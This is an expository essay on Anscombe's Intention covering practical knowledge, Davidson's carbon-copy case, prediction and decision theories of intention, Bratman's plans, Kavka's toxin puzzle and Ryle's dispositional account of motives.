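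Some philosophers have nonetheless tried to base an agent's knowledge of what she is doing on her sense of her body. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe’s Intention §32ff*, replies that signals from the muscles take some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, whereas a teacher who has planned her writing on the board knows what she is going to write before she lifts the chalk. One might answer that before she starts she knows only her plan. Newstead's other point is harder to answer because it concerns the description under which the teacher knows her action. She might learn from bodily feedback that her arm is moving to the right, but she knows that she is writing up the homework.

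### The shopper and the detective

The further a description of an action extends beyond the agent's body, the odder it seems that she should know without looking that she is doing it. In §28 Anscombe asks whether someone can know without observation that he is painting a wall yellow. The problem is sharper in §29. Opening a window is making certain movements with a certain result, so to know that one is opening it is to know that those movements are having that result. An onlooker knows this by looking. If the agent knows it in some other way, it can seem that she really knows something else, such as her intention, and learns about the window by observation like everybody else.

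Anscombe denies that an agent who opens a window knows only her intention or only the movement of her arm. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, connects this denial with Anscombe's formula "I do what happens". If the agent's knowledge were so limited, the opening of the window would look like an accidental consequence of what she did. The agent and the onlooker must therefore know the same event, but in different ways.

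To explain the difference, Anscombe imagines a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists match. Suppose the shopper's list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can fix it by going back to the shop, but not by changing his list. But if the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his record, and he should correct it. Philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*, because the shopper's basket has to fit his list, whereas the detective's list has to fit the basket.

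Someone can be in the shopper's position without having a list. In §32 a man says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. His words were false, but Anscombe says that the mistake was one of performance and not of judgment, a phrase she credits to the Greek philosopher Theophrastus. We would tell him that he had pressed the wrong button rather than that he had described his action wrongly.

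A list alone is not knowledge, since a man can carry one and buy nothing. But if he is shopping from it properly, anyone could learn what he is buying by reading it. The list would be right, and not by coincidence, because he bought the butter to follow the list. The detective's list is right because it matches what is in the basket, while the shopper's list is the reason those things are in the basket. This is roughly what Anscombe means in §48 when she takes over a formula from Thomas Aquinas and calls practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands". Speculative knowledge, such as the detective's, depends instead on the things it is about.

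In Anscombe's purest example (§45), a man directs the construction of a building he cannot see, only by giving orders, and receives no reports. She admits that he would need a superhuman imagination. Özaltun explains that someone who is only musing about how a house might be built can leave the doors vague, but this man has to settle every step, in an order that would produce a house. If the builders do as he says, he knows what they have built without having looked.

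One lazy bricklayer could make the director wrong about what is being built without his ever hearing of it, so his knowledge seems to rest on obedience he cannot check. In ordinary action, the agent's own hands take the place of the builders. Anscombe relies on the hands doing what the agent supposes they are doing, and says in §48 that under the more immediate descriptions of an action, failure to do so is "necessarily the rare exception". Newstead takes "necessarily" to mean more than that such failures happen to be infrequent. If what people did regularly failed to match what they took themselves to be doing, we could not say what they intended in the first place. This is plausible for pressing buttons and opening windows, but less so for curing a patient or winning an argument, which people quite often fail to do.

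### In what sense a cause

When Anscombe says that knowledge causes what it is knowledge of, she is commonly read as meaning a *formal* cause in Aristotle's sense, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, rather than an *efficient* cause, which brings it about. In Schwenkler's example, a woman named Vashti moves her hand to crack an egg, cracks the egg to make a soufflé and makes the soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. These steps form a single action, ordered as means and ends, because Vashti understands what she is doing in that way. The movements and the broken shell would not by themselves amount to making breakfast.

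Campbell's *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge* shows with an example why this knowledge must be of a special kind. Suppose I am drinking my coffee and sloshing some of it out of the cup, and I know I am doing both. If I did not know I was drinking my coffee, I would not be doing it intentionally. But I know about the sloshing only because it is happening, and knowing about it does not make it intentional. Similarly, the man at the pump can hear it clicking, but knowing about the rhythm in this way does not make it intentional.

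*Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* argues that practical knowledge is an action's efficient cause as well as its formal cause, meaning that it also brings the action about. Schwenkler takes a middle position, adding to the formal reading that the agent uses her knowledge to *guide* what she does, for instance by hitting the egg a little harder when it doesn't crack. Something like this seems necessary, because if Vashti's understanding only classified her movements, it wouldn't explain why she keeps making the right ones.

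A further difficulty is what an agent knows when her action fails. In §45 Anscombe imagines writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut, and says that her knowledge would have been the same even if the chalk had left nothing legible. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* accepts this, and holds that other people can correct only the agent's execution of what she is doing, not her description of it. Özaltun quotes John McDowell's opposing view that there is knowledge in intention only if what the agent says is happening is really happening. McDowell's view fits the ordinary meaning of "know" better, since nobody can know that she has written something she hasn't written. It also fits Anscombe's own demand in §8 for a contrast between knowing and merely thinking that one knows. When the chalk fails, it seems best to say that the writer knows what she meant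 to write.

### Ten carbon copies

The agents in the examples so far have been confident. Donald Davidson imagines a man pressing hard on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, intending to make ten legible copies. The man doubts whether the impression is reaching the bottom. If it is, Davidson says, the man is certainly making ten copies intentionally. But the man does not confidently believe that he is making ten copies, and it seems that nobody can know what he doesn't believe. Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, quotes a companion case, in which a man writes a will to provide for his children and doubts until his death whether it will do so.

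These cases are meant to challenge the claim that whoever is doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it. Anscombe first supported the claim by arguing that someone who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" refuses the question "Why?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people normally say this when they had no idea what they were doing. The man making copies has some idea, and if asked why he was making ten, he would probably say that the committee has ten members and that he hopes the copying is working. So the question "Why?" applies to him although he is in doubt, and Anscombe needs another reply to Davidson.

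**The action is still in progress.** Michael Thompson considers the sentence "He is making ten copies." It can be true even if the man never finishes, just as a man hit by a car partway across the road was crossing it, and it can be true even while he is making a mistake. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, gives the example of driving to a friend's house, which I am still doing when I take a wrong turning. Someone making carbon copies ordinarily writes on the top sheet and then checks the stack. If only seven copies have come out, he takes them away and writes again to make the other three. He was making ten copies all along and knew it, though he didn't know that one pressing would be enough. When he finds only seven, he learns that he hasn't finished, not that he has failed.

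This fits Thompson's view that to intend to do something is to be already on the way to doing it. The agent has practical knowledge of what she is doing only while there is more of it to come. That knowledge is of a process she is already engaged in, which unites its stages even while she stops for lunch. Thompson's view does not include a state of mind that comes before the action and sets it off.

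The reply works less well if the copier has only one attempt, say in a copying contest. He is then making ten copies only if the impression is going all the way through, and he doesn't know whether it is. Thompson and Will Small accept this but deny that he makes the copies intentionally, comparing his success to winning a lottery. Kirley objects that they have confused luck with surprise. If you roll a die and win unless it lands on a number you named beforehand, you would hardly be surprised to win, but you would still win by luck. A nervous dancer who expects to miss a difficult step may be astonished to get it right, but she still does it intentionally, because she knows how. The copier resembles the dancer if he can make ten copies in one attempt and could do it again.

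Kirley seems to be right about this, so Thompson's reply has to count some skilled but uncertain successes as flukes. Stathopoulos suggests that Anscombe's defenders might accept a more general restriction. Some descriptions, such as "winning the race", are true of a person only if she is going to succeed, and perhaps nobody does such things intentionally. On this view, a runner runs intentionally and may win, but she doesn't win intentionally. The view is consistent, but it implies that many things people would say they did on purpose were not intentional. Followers of Anscombe also face a problem if practical knowledge stops when the action is complete. The woman who has just written her name on the board would then have no practical knowledge that she wrote it, though Anscombe appears to have thought that she does.

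**Knowledge without belief.** Campbell rejects the assumption that all knowledge involves belief, arguing that ordinary knowledge does but practical knowledge involves intention instead. Some evidence for this is what people claim when they turn out not to have known something. For example, someone might say she is going to the bar, then meet her housemate, get talking and absent-mindedly walk home with her. When her friend rings to ask where she is, she will say that she meant to go to the bar, not that she believed she was going there because all the evidence pointed to it.

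If this is right, Davidson cannot argue directly from the copier's lack of belief to a lack of knowledge. But this view requires a new theory of knowledge in general, and Campbell adopts John Hyman's, on which knowing a fact is being able to have it as one's reason for doing, believing or wanting something. Belief ordinarily gives a person this ability, but when the fact is that she is intentionally doing something, her intention gives it to her.

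This probably doesn't help the copier who has only one attempt, though. Suppose a colleague offers to run off some more copies. The confident copier can turn her down *because he is making ten*. The doubtful copier can only turn her down because he is trying to make ten, or because he may be making ten. So even by Hyman's standard, he seems not to know that he is making ten copies. Campbell mainly refers the reader to Thompson on the problem of doubt. The proposal does more to explain why a mismatch is a mistake in performance, since people can fail to live up to their intentions but not, in the same sense, to their beliefs. A rival group of philosophers explains practical knowledge by treating intention as a kind of belief, so Davidson's objection applies to them in its original form.

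The remaining option is to say that agents know what they are doing only in central cases, and to admit exceptions. In an example from Schwenkler, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man is filling a cistern to poison a household. He knows that several of the cisterns around him are broken but not which ones, and his own happens to be sound. He can say why he is filling it and is in full control of what he is doing, so his success does not seem to be a fluke. Yet the most he can honestly say is that he thinks he is filling it. Thompson's comparison with the lottery does not help with this case.

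Juan Piñeros Glasscock has a more general argument for the same conclusion. Suppose the pump is failing so gradually that the man at the handle can't detect the change from one moment to the next. At some point he stops filling the tank. Just before that point he is still filling it intentionally, but his belief that he is filling it could so easily have been false that it hardly counts as knowledge.

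Schwenkler argues that the account itself allows for such cases. A god who created things simply by thinking them could not be wrong about what it was making, but people work with existing materials that may not behave as they intend. A person can therefore be mistaken about what she is intentionally doing, and can sometimes know it only by looking. On this view, agents *normally* know what they are doing, and this is no accident, since this knowledge allows them to guide their actions.

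This seems the best of the replies, and it matches Anscombe's treatment of the doodler, which also depends on what people can usually say. But it means that the agent's knowledge is no longer a test that every intentional action must pass. Something else has to make the man's filling of the cistern intentional, and a defender of guiding states will say it is the intention guiding him. Anscombe would presumably point to his reasons and the order of his means and ends, which remain even when he is in doubt.

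### Why the agent's word counts, and when it doesn't

Sarah Paul instead explains the agent's authority by inference. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a person knows what she intends and knows that she generally carries out her intentions, and from this she infers what she is doing. The inference may be so fast and automatic that she never notices it. This easily explains why she does better than her husband, who has to work without the first premise. But it leaves open how she knows what she intends. If she finds the intention by looking inward, the old difficulties about identifying it come back.

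On Anscombe's account, an agent's word about what she is doing carries weight because, when all goes well, she is working to make it true, not because she has a better view of it than anyone else. This shows in how people contradict her. In an example in §31, a man says that he is poisoning the inhabitants of a house, and the natural retort is "You won't, for I'm going to stop you". Someone who says this doesn't dispute that the man is trying to poison them, but proposes to prevent it. If a detective had reported that the man was poisoning them, we would contradict the detective by producing evidence.

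Other people can still correct what an agent says, both about what is happening and about what she intends. If she says that she is drinking her own coffee and a friend points out that the cup is his, she was wrong about what was happening. Normally she puts the cup down and picks up her own, which confirms that she meant to drink her own coffee. If she says "Oh, so it is" and goes on drinking, her friend has reason to doubt that she ever cared whose coffee it was. Other people can also test what she says against the rest of her conduct, as Anscombe does in §25 with the man who claims that he was only doing his job. Anscombe remarks in §27 that when no such check is available and only the agent can say what she intends, "knows" means only "can say".

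*Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* gives the example of someone on the stairs who is asked whether she is fetching her camera. She says that she is looking for the camera's manual, because she is planning a long exposure later. Her husband at the party may then have to withdraw his remark about the camera. She need not have put that thought into words before anyone asked. If her answer is true, she will walk past the camera on the bedside table and keep opening drawers until she finds the manual. If she picks up the camera and comes straight back down, her husband can fairly ask whether she changed her mind.

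## Is an intention a prediction or a decision?

Suppose a woman tells her husband that she is going upstairs to look for a manual. Her statement is like a prediction, because a few minutes later he can see whether it was true. It is also like a report of a decision, because if she comes down with a camera instead, he asks whether she changed her mind. Philosophers have built a theory of intention on each comparison. On the first theory, to intend to do something is, at least in part, to believe that one will do it. On the second, an intention is what a person has once she has decided to do something.

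### Predictions and estimates

In §2, Anscombe defines "prediction" widely enough to include expressions of intention. A prediction in her sense is something said about the future that people can later repeat with the tense changed and call true or false in light of what has happened. Estimates of the future fit this definition, and so do orders. The order "You will report at nine" is a prediction in this sense because by five past nine it is either true or false that the soldier reported at nine.

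Anscombe's most useful example is a doctor who tells a patient, in front of a nurse, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre." With this one sentence he expresses his intention, gives the nurse an order and informs the patient. The patient would say that the doctor had told him what was going to happen. Yet the doctor has not estimated anything, since he did not study the nurse's habits and conclude that she would probably go. So an expression of intention can give information about the future, as a prediction does, and not only about the speaker.

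Wittgenstein had made a similar point in the *Investigations*. In §629 he says that people who discuss whether we can know the future forget that we predict our own voluntary movements. He then compares a gymnastics pupil, who gives himself orders and carries them out, with someone who has watched how metals react to acids and predicts the next reaction. In §631 a man says that he is about to take two powders and that he will be sick half an hour later. He makes both kinds of prediction, but bases only the second on what he has observed. Wittgenstein thinks it explains nothing to say that the man is the agent in the first case and an observer in the second. This seems right, because we were trying to understand what an agent is in a position to say.

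Anscombe distinguishes an expression of intention from a prediction by how the speaker would justify it, if she can justify it at all (§3). Suppose a student says "I am going to fail this exam", and a friend replies that she can't be that bad at the subject. If the student was estimating her chances, the reply is relevant, and she might answer that she has failed every other exam in the class. If she means to fail, her friend has misunderstood her, and she might explain that she wants to annoy her parents. Speaks, who supplies both answers, also considers a third, "Because I always do what I want." This is evidence that she will fail, but only to someone who already thinks she intends to.

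The distinction relies on the difference between evidence and reasons for acting, which Anscombe has not yet explained in §3. She returns to the distinction in §50, after introducing her question "Why?", and says that a prediction expresses an intention when that question applies to it. The student who fears that she will fail can also answer a question beginning with "Why?", but only with evidence. The student who means to fail can even say "I just want to, that's all" (an answer Anscombe discusses in §51), which would be absurd as a defence of an estimate.

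An expression of intention can be false in two ways. The student who says she is going to fail may be lying, because she has no intention of failing and plans to revise all weekend. Or she may mean what she says and then pass, perhaps because she changes her mind in the exam room. In the second case she spoke sincerely, but what she said was false. Anscombe's example is St Peter, who told Jesus that he would never deny him and then denied him before morning, though he had neither lied nor changed his mind.

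The second kind of falsity would be impossible if the student were only describing her present state of mind. Someone who truthfully says she has a headache was not wrong if it later clears up. So the prediction view is right that an expression of intention is about what will happen, but it doesn't follow that the intention is a belief about what will happen.

### Intending as believing

Some philosophers have thought that an intention is a prediction, or at least includes one. In *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, Hampshire and Hart (1958) held that someone who intends to do a thing is certain that he will do it, and that this certainty comes from making up his mind, not from evidence. If a man says he already knows from his past record what he will do, he is treating the matter as not his to decide.

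Paul Grice argued in 1971 that, strictly speaking, nobody intends to do something unless he is sure that he will do it. In his example, a man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. When a friend tells him he will enjoy it, the man replies that he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. The baffled friend tells him he should have said that he intended to go if he was not in prison, or that he hoped to go.

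"Intending", a 1978 paper in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), offers another explanation of why the friend is baffled. Someone who *says* that he intends to go usually entitles his hearers to believe that he will be there, and so represents himself as believing it. The belief may therefore come with the announcement rather than the intention. Davidson also argues that the friend's correction would never end. The man also won't be at the concert if he falls ill or changes his mind, and once he has added every such condition, he is saying that he intends to go if nothing stops him, which is hardly informative. A genuine condition gives the person a reason. Someone who intends to leave a party early if the music is too loud regards loud music as a reason to leave, but prison is not a reason for or against going to a concert.

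This seems to be the better account of the conversation, though it still gives belief a role. Davidson accepts that nobody can intend to do what he believes is impossible. If the man had already begun a ten-year prison sentence, he could wish he were going to the concert but not intend to go.

Grice saw a difficulty in identifying intentions with beliefs. If deciding to do something were just coming to believe that one will do it, people would constantly form beliefs without enough prior evidence, which he called "licensed wishful thinking". He preferred to say that a person first wills something and then infers what she will do from the state of her will and her knowledge of her abilities. The belief is then a by-product, because the willing already gets her to act.

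David Velleman gives the belief a larger role. In his 1989 account, an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment and that the person recognises as doing so. People want to know what they are doing. If the woman expects to go upstairs, she can satisfy this want by going, so her expectation helps to move her. Before she made up her mind, she lacked evidence that she would go, but now she has plenty, because she knows what she intends and that her intention will be effective.

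The Stanford entry on intention sets out two objections. Michael Bratman pointed out that people also expect to trip over a step or mispronounce a word. If a desire for self-knowledge moved them to do whatever they expected to do, it ought to move them to trip. In the other objection, a man at the edge of a chasm has no evidence that he can leap it, but he knows that he would succeed if he believed he would. Believing it would give him the evidence, yet forming such a belief looks more like an act of faith than like ordinary intending. Kieran Setiya, who wrote the entry, suggests that the man lacks know-how. The woman knows how to climb stairs and fetch things, which may entitle her to believe, without prior evidence, that she is going to do so.

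Setiya thinks an intention is a belief about what one is doing or going to do, which can also guide and motivate the action. Such views are attractive partly because they explain why intentions ought to be consistent, since beliefs ought to be. They may also explain why people should intend the means to their ends. Suppose the woman intends to photograph the garden on Saturday and thinks she must charge the battery first, but neither intends to charge it nor believes that she will. If her intention is a belief, she has failed to draw an obvious conclusion from her own beliefs. Bratman replies that she could correct that failure merely by coming to believe that she will charge the battery, when she needs to intend to charge it.

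The most direct counterexamples are people who intend to do things without believing that they will. Davidson's man with the carbon paper is one. Setiya describes another, a patient recovering from paralysis who tries to clench his fist behind his back while his hand is anaesthetised. He succeeds, apparently intentionally, but does not believe that he is clenching it. Bratman gives a more ordinary case, a man who intends to post some bills on the way to work but knows how forgetful he is.

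One can reply that these people only intend to *try*. This sounds reasonable for the patient but not for the forgetful man, who may well not believe that he will even try. It also implies that a person who tries and fails has done everything she intended. Setiya gives a better reply, which is that belief comes in degrees, and someone who forms an intention may only have to become more confident that he will act than he would otherwise have been. The forgetful man knows that he is more likely to post the bills now that he intends to.

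Anscombe's example in §52 is harder to explain if an intention is a prediction. A man could be as certain as possible that he will break down under torture and still be determined not to. His resolve may make him slightly more confident that he will hold out, but he still believes he will talk. If his determination were a belief that he would stay silent, he would be contradicting himself, and he does not seem to be confused. A defender of the prediction view could say that he intends only to hold out as long as he can, although he might not put it that way.

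Davidson thought the best argument against identifying intentions with beliefs was that reasons for intending differ from reasons for believing. A sailor sees a squall coming, wants to keep his boat from capsizing and intends to reduce the mainsail. The squall and the danger are his reasons for intending this. They are not in themselves reasons to believe that he *will* reduce it, although somebody who knew what the sailor had seen and wanted might use them to predict what he would do. Velleman replies that practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning. Setiya can avoid that claim by saying that an intention involves a belief but must also be assessed by reasons for acting. This is more plausible, but it loses much of the appeal of comparing intentions to forecasts.

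A belief needs an object, just as an intention does, so the theory that an intention is a kind of belief gives us something to put after "She intends". It doesn't explain why this has to be something for her to do, or why some beliefs about one's own conduct are not intentions. The man at the pump believes that he will fill the tank and that he will wear out his shoes, and both beliefs have definite objects. To pick out the one that is an intention, a defender of the theory has to say which belief is guiding the man, or which one he has the right kind of reasons for. The defender is then relying on the distinction Anscombe drew by asking the man why he was pumping.

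### What deciding produces

The shoe example looks easier to explain if we think of intentions in terms of decisions, because the man decided to fill the tank but never decided to wear out his shoes. On the simplest version of this view, deciding is an event, and an intention is the state it leaves a person in until he acts or changes his mind. This would explain why someone who has just made up her mind can say what she intends without looking for evidence.

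People intend many things they have never decided to do. Davidson begins "Intending" with someone who intends to build a squirrel house without having decided to, deliberated about it or formed an intention to do it. A man who brushes his teeth every night intends to brush them tonight, and it would be strange to ask him when he decided. Someone who explains intention by decision can stretch the word "decide" to cover every way of coming to have an intention, including ways so gradual that the person could not say when it happened. Davidson's only objection to this proposal is that it tells us so little, because it makes an intention the state that results from coming to have an intention.

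The view would be more informative if deciding were something we already understood, such as promising or ordering oneself to do something. Davidson has good reasons for denying that it is either. Someone who changes his mind about a squirrel house does not owe himself an explanation, as he would owe a friend one if he changed his mind and broke a promise to him. A person can disobey an order only while it is in force, but an intention is no longer in force once he has dropped it. Promises also depend on public conventions, and there are none for forming intentions.

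Wittgenstein was suspicious of decisions for another reason. In §631 he says that treating the man's decision as the one essential thing behind his announcement about the powders can only mislead us. Other things, such as a headache, a doctor's advice and a look at the clock, may also have led up to the announcement. The decision view also doesn't help explain the object of an intention. "She has decided" prompts the question "To do what?" just as "She intends" does, and the woman must have in mind what she might do before she can decide to do it.

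### Davidson's unconditional judgement

Davidson's own proposal is about the intention a person ends up with, whether or not she formed it by deciding. He first asks whether intending is a kind of wanting. Someone may want to go to London next week, and be able to, but not intend to go because the trip would interfere with things he wants more. So Davidson must explain what a person who intends to go has that this person lacks.

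Davidson's answer depends on a distinction between two sorts of value judgement. Someone who wants something sweet holds that eating something sweet is desirable *in so far as* it is sweet. Davidson calls this a prima facie judgement. It does not imply that eating every sweet thing is desirable, so it is consistent with his also holding that eating poison is undesirable, even if some sweets are poisoned. When he eats a sweet, he treats its sweetness as enough to act on, and his action corresponds to what Davidson calls an all-out or unconditional judgement that eating this sweet is desirable.

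Intentions for the future raise a problem because there is no particular action to judge yet. The person can only judge a kind of action, and some actions of that kind would be mad. Davidson's solution is that an intention is an unconditional judgement in favour of doing something of a certain kind, *given what the person believes about the future*. For example, he intends to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow. He won't eat it if he isn't hungry, but he thinks he will be. He relies on this belief when he forms the intention, but it isn't part of what he intends. This explains why "I intend to do it, but perhaps I won't" sounds odd without being a contradiction.

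On Davidson's account, a person intends an action under the description that makes it seem worth doing, so the man with the sweet intends to eat something sweet and does not intend to move his jaw. This is close to Anscombe's view that his answers to "Why?" show what he intends. But Davidson takes for granted that a judgement can be about eating a sweet.

Bratman found a serious weakness in the account. Suppose a man has two equally good routes to work. If he must judge one route better than the other in order to intend to take it, he cannot intend to take either. If he need only judge that it is no worse, he could intend to take both this morning, though he knows he can take only one. People also intend things against their better judgement, as when a smoker concludes that she ought to give up but decides to go on smoking. Davidson replies that she judges giving up to be better in light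 of everything she has considered, yet judges unconditionally that smoking is better. Few philosophers have accepted this, since it seems that she can make the unconditional judgement against smoking and still smoke.

### Bratman's plans

Davidson compares an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable now, and says it need not be a commitment. Bratman thinks this leaves out what intentions are for. On his view, a woman who resolves on Monday to photograph the garden on Saturday has settled what to do that day. She doesn't reconsider every morning, although she could if something important came up. She can now work out what else she needs to do, such as charging the camera battery, and she turns down an invitation to spend Saturday in London. Her plan is only partial, and she may wait to see the weather before choosing a time of day.

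Forming intentions in advance lets people decide when they have time to think, carry out projects that take weeks, and tell others what to expect of them. For this to work, their intentions have to be consistent with each other and with what they believe, and they have to intend the means they think necessary to their ends. Bratman's theory easily accounts for the man with two routes to work, since he can settle on one without thinking it better.

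It is hard to explain why anyone should stick to a plan. If deciding to do something gave a person a new reason to do it, she could make a foolish action more reasonable just by choosing it. Bratman therefore denied that intentions work by adding reasons, and in 1987 he appealed to the long-run benefits of being someone who plans. But a generally useful habit can still lead a person to do something silly on a particular day. He later said that people are only required to avoid certain combinations, such as intending an end while not intending a means they believe necessary. A woman who intends to take photographs and believes she must first charge her battery can meet this requirement by charging it or by giving up on the photographs.

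Bratman also has to separate doing something intentionally from intending to do it. In his best-known example, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both. If he hits one, he does so intentionally. But if he intends to hit that one, he must also intend to hit the other, and his intentions are then inconsistent with what he knows. Bratman concludes that the man intends neither and is only *endeavouring* to hit each. Hugh McCann objects that this multiplies states that are rather like intentions. One could say instead that the man intends to hit both targets and that inconsistency is sometimes reasonable.

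The doodler is a more awkward case, because she draws intentionally but has no plan and no question to settle. Bratman allows that there may be intentional action without intention. This is coherent, but it gives up some of the unity that Anscombe saw in our talk of intention. His theory works best for intentions like the one for Saturday, which last for days and have to fit in with other intentions. Again, we have to be told what a plan is a plan to do.

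### A million dollars for an intention

If forming an intention were an inner act like reciting a word to oneself, people could do it whenever they had something to gain. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) tests this with an imagined offer. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, you will have the money by 10 a.m., hours before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind.

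You would gladly drink the toxin if you had to, because a million dollars is well worth a day's illness. But you don't have to drink it to get the money. By ten o'clock you will either have the money or not, so drinking in the afternoon would only add a day of pain. You can see this before midnight. If you plan to form the intention now and drop it after breakfast, then you don't intend to drink.

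The contract forbids you to give yourself a separate reason to drink the toxin. You may not promise someone else that you will drink it, arrange for your fortune to go to a political party you hate if you don't, or hire a killer to make sure you do. You also may not have a hypnotist implant the intention. All you can do at five to twelve is tell yourself that you will drink the toxin, which is not the same as intending to.

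Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. Just as our evidence limits what we can believe, our reasons for acting limit what we can intend. The money gives you a reason to *intend* to drink but no reason to *drink*, and an intention has to be based on reasons for the act itself. Anscombe's test from §22 gives the same result. You accept that drinking won't get you the money, so getting it can't be your purpose in drinking.

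Anscombe also allows that people can act intentionally "for no particular reason", so one may ask why you could not intend to drink the toxin for no particular reason. Perhaps someone reckless could, but a person who knowingly gave himself a day of pain for no reason would be as puzzling as the man who spread green books on his roof. He also would not be drinking the toxin for the million dollars.

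David Gauthier disagrees with Kavka. He has argued that it can be rational to form the intention and then drink, because someone who does both ends up richer than someone who does neither. This is attractive if one thinks, as Bratman does, that settled questions should usually stay settled. But the case is extreme, since you can foresee on Monday night exactly why you will want to reopen the question on Tuesday. Mele observes in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that most commentators have discussed what it would be *rational* to intend, although the puzzle also raises the question of what a person can intend at all.

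*Toxic intentions* reports three experiments whose results suggest that the everyday concept of intention does not include Kavka's restriction, and that people regard intentions as no less voluntary than decisions. This should worry anyone who, like Anscombe, appeals to what competent speakers understand. Still, what people say about an imaginary billionaire's offer doesn't show that they could form the intention and earn the money themselves. It may also be just as hard to *decide* to drink the toxin as to intend to, if you know that you will have no reason to drink it. So the puzzle need not separate intending from deciding. It counts against the idea that either is an inner act we can perform at will, and it shows that whether we can intend to do something depends mainly on the reasons for doing it.

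### Why Anscombe begins with expression

Velleman, Davidson and Bratman all ask what sort of state a person is in when she intends something. Anscombe's first heading in §1 is the *expression* of intention, as when someone says "I'm going for a walk", though philosophers often assume it is about this state. Richard Moran and Martin Stone point out the difference in *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* (2017). They argue that it is not just a matter of presentation, because a philosopher who begins with *having* an intention has already assumed that intending is a state, and has only to find out which state it is and whether it explains the other two uses.

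Moran and Stone ask what an expression of intention can do that a natural indication cannot, and discuss contradiction and commitment. A man who reaches for his coat gives a natural indication that he is about to leave, but nobody can contradict the gesture. If he says "I'm leaving", his wife can answer "No, you're not, you promised to help clear up", and if he is still there an hour later, she can remind him of what he said. We may then find fault with what he did rather than with the accuracy of his words, as we do when a shopper comes home with the wrong thing.

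An intention can exist without anybody expressing it. Anscombe notes in §2 that this distinguishes intentions from orders, which have to be given. So we can still ask what the man expresses. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* says Moran and Stone find in Anscombe the view, familiar from Thompson, that someone who intends to act is already on the way to acting. Ordinary speech gives this some support. On Monday the woman can say "I'm photographing the garden on Saturday", although she has not touched the camera. We also freely explain actions and intentions in terms of each other. We can say she is charging the battery because she *is photographing* the garden on Saturday or because she *intends to*, and it makes little difference which.

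The Stanford entry replies that some intentions require no preparation, such as an intention to blink at three o'clock tomorrow afternoon. Even when there is preparation, buying flour and eggs is not yet baking a cake. If a defender says that the process has begun very faintly, it is hard to see what would count as its not having begun. Someone who believes in states of intending can also explain why we switch so easily between "is doing" and "intends to do", since a person doing one thing for the sake of another normally intends the other.

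Starting with the expression of an intention makes it easier to identify the intention's object. A philosopher who starts with a belief, a judgement or a plan has to say what it is about, usually with a phrase such as "to photograph the garden". Someone who expresses an intention utters that phrase herself, and we can ask her what she means if it is unclear. But this doesn't explain how her words come to be about the garden. It also doesn't tell us what is true of her on Tuesday, when she is busy at work and has neither told anyone about Saturday nor prepared for it. If a colleague asked about her weekend, she would still say that she was going to photograph the garden.

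## Is an intention a disposition or a purpose?

On Tuesday the woman is at her desk and has done nothing about the garden. But she would mention the photographs if a colleague asked about her weekend, turn down a trip to London, and go out with her camera on a fine Saturday. Philosophers call a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances a disposition. A thing can have a disposition without ever showing it, as a fragile glass may never break.

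The view that an intention is a disposition attracts people who have rejected the idea that it is a feeling. A glass can be fragile without undergoing anything, and it stays fragile overnight. Likewise, an intention lasts through a night's sleep, and it may never be carried out. Someone who thinks intentions are dispositions can accept all of Wittgenstein's points about tickles and undertones and still say that something is true of the woman on Tuesday.

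### Ryle's vain man

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) made more use of dispositions than any earlier book about the mind. Ryle attacks the idea that a hidden inner event produces each voluntary action. A man who frowns on purpose, he says, does only one thing, rather than one thing with his forehead and another in "a second metaphorical place". His frown still differs in character from an involuntary one that would look the same in a photograph. Ryle also distinguishes feelings such as twinges, pangs and throbs, which are occurrences, from inclinations, which he equates with motives and classes as propensities rather than occurrences.

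If someone asks why a glass broke, we can answer that a stone hit it or that it was brittle. Brittleness made the glass the sort of thing that breaks when a stone hits it, and was not a second event alongside the blow. Ryle thought that "He boasted from vanity" explains a boast in the same way. According to Maria Alvarez's *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* (2015), Ryle took the sentence to mean that the man boasted and that his boasting fits a law-like statement about him: whenever he sees a chance of winning other people's admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. Ryle called such statements "inference tickets" because they entitle us to infer what a man will do next from what we know about him.

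Anscombe objects in §13 of *Intention* that, on Ryle's account, a man could not boast from vanity unless he behaved vainly always or very often, which seems false. A modest man who has just won a prize may boast from vanity at one dinner and never do it again. One of Ryle's defenders replied that a law-like statement about what someone does in certain situations implies nothing about how often he does it. Alvarez thinks this reply misses the point, and she is right, because the modest man may have plenty of other chances to boast and take none of them.

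Alvarez also explains why Ryle overlooked something so obvious. Suppose a man gives up a well-paid job for a humble government post, and we wonder whether he did it from patriotism or to escape military service. He may not be frank, so we consider his character, such as whether he is timid or cares about money. Character is good evidence of motive, but people sometimes act out of character. Besides, a person counts as generous only because he has acted from generosity often enough, so he must be able to act from generosity before he has the trait.

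Ryle was writing about motives, and Anscombe holds that motive is a wider notion than intention. But her complaint is even more damaging to a dispositional account of intentions. Vanity is a trait that some people have, but nobody has a standing tendency to leave birthday parties to fetch her camera, and the woman may do it only once in her life.

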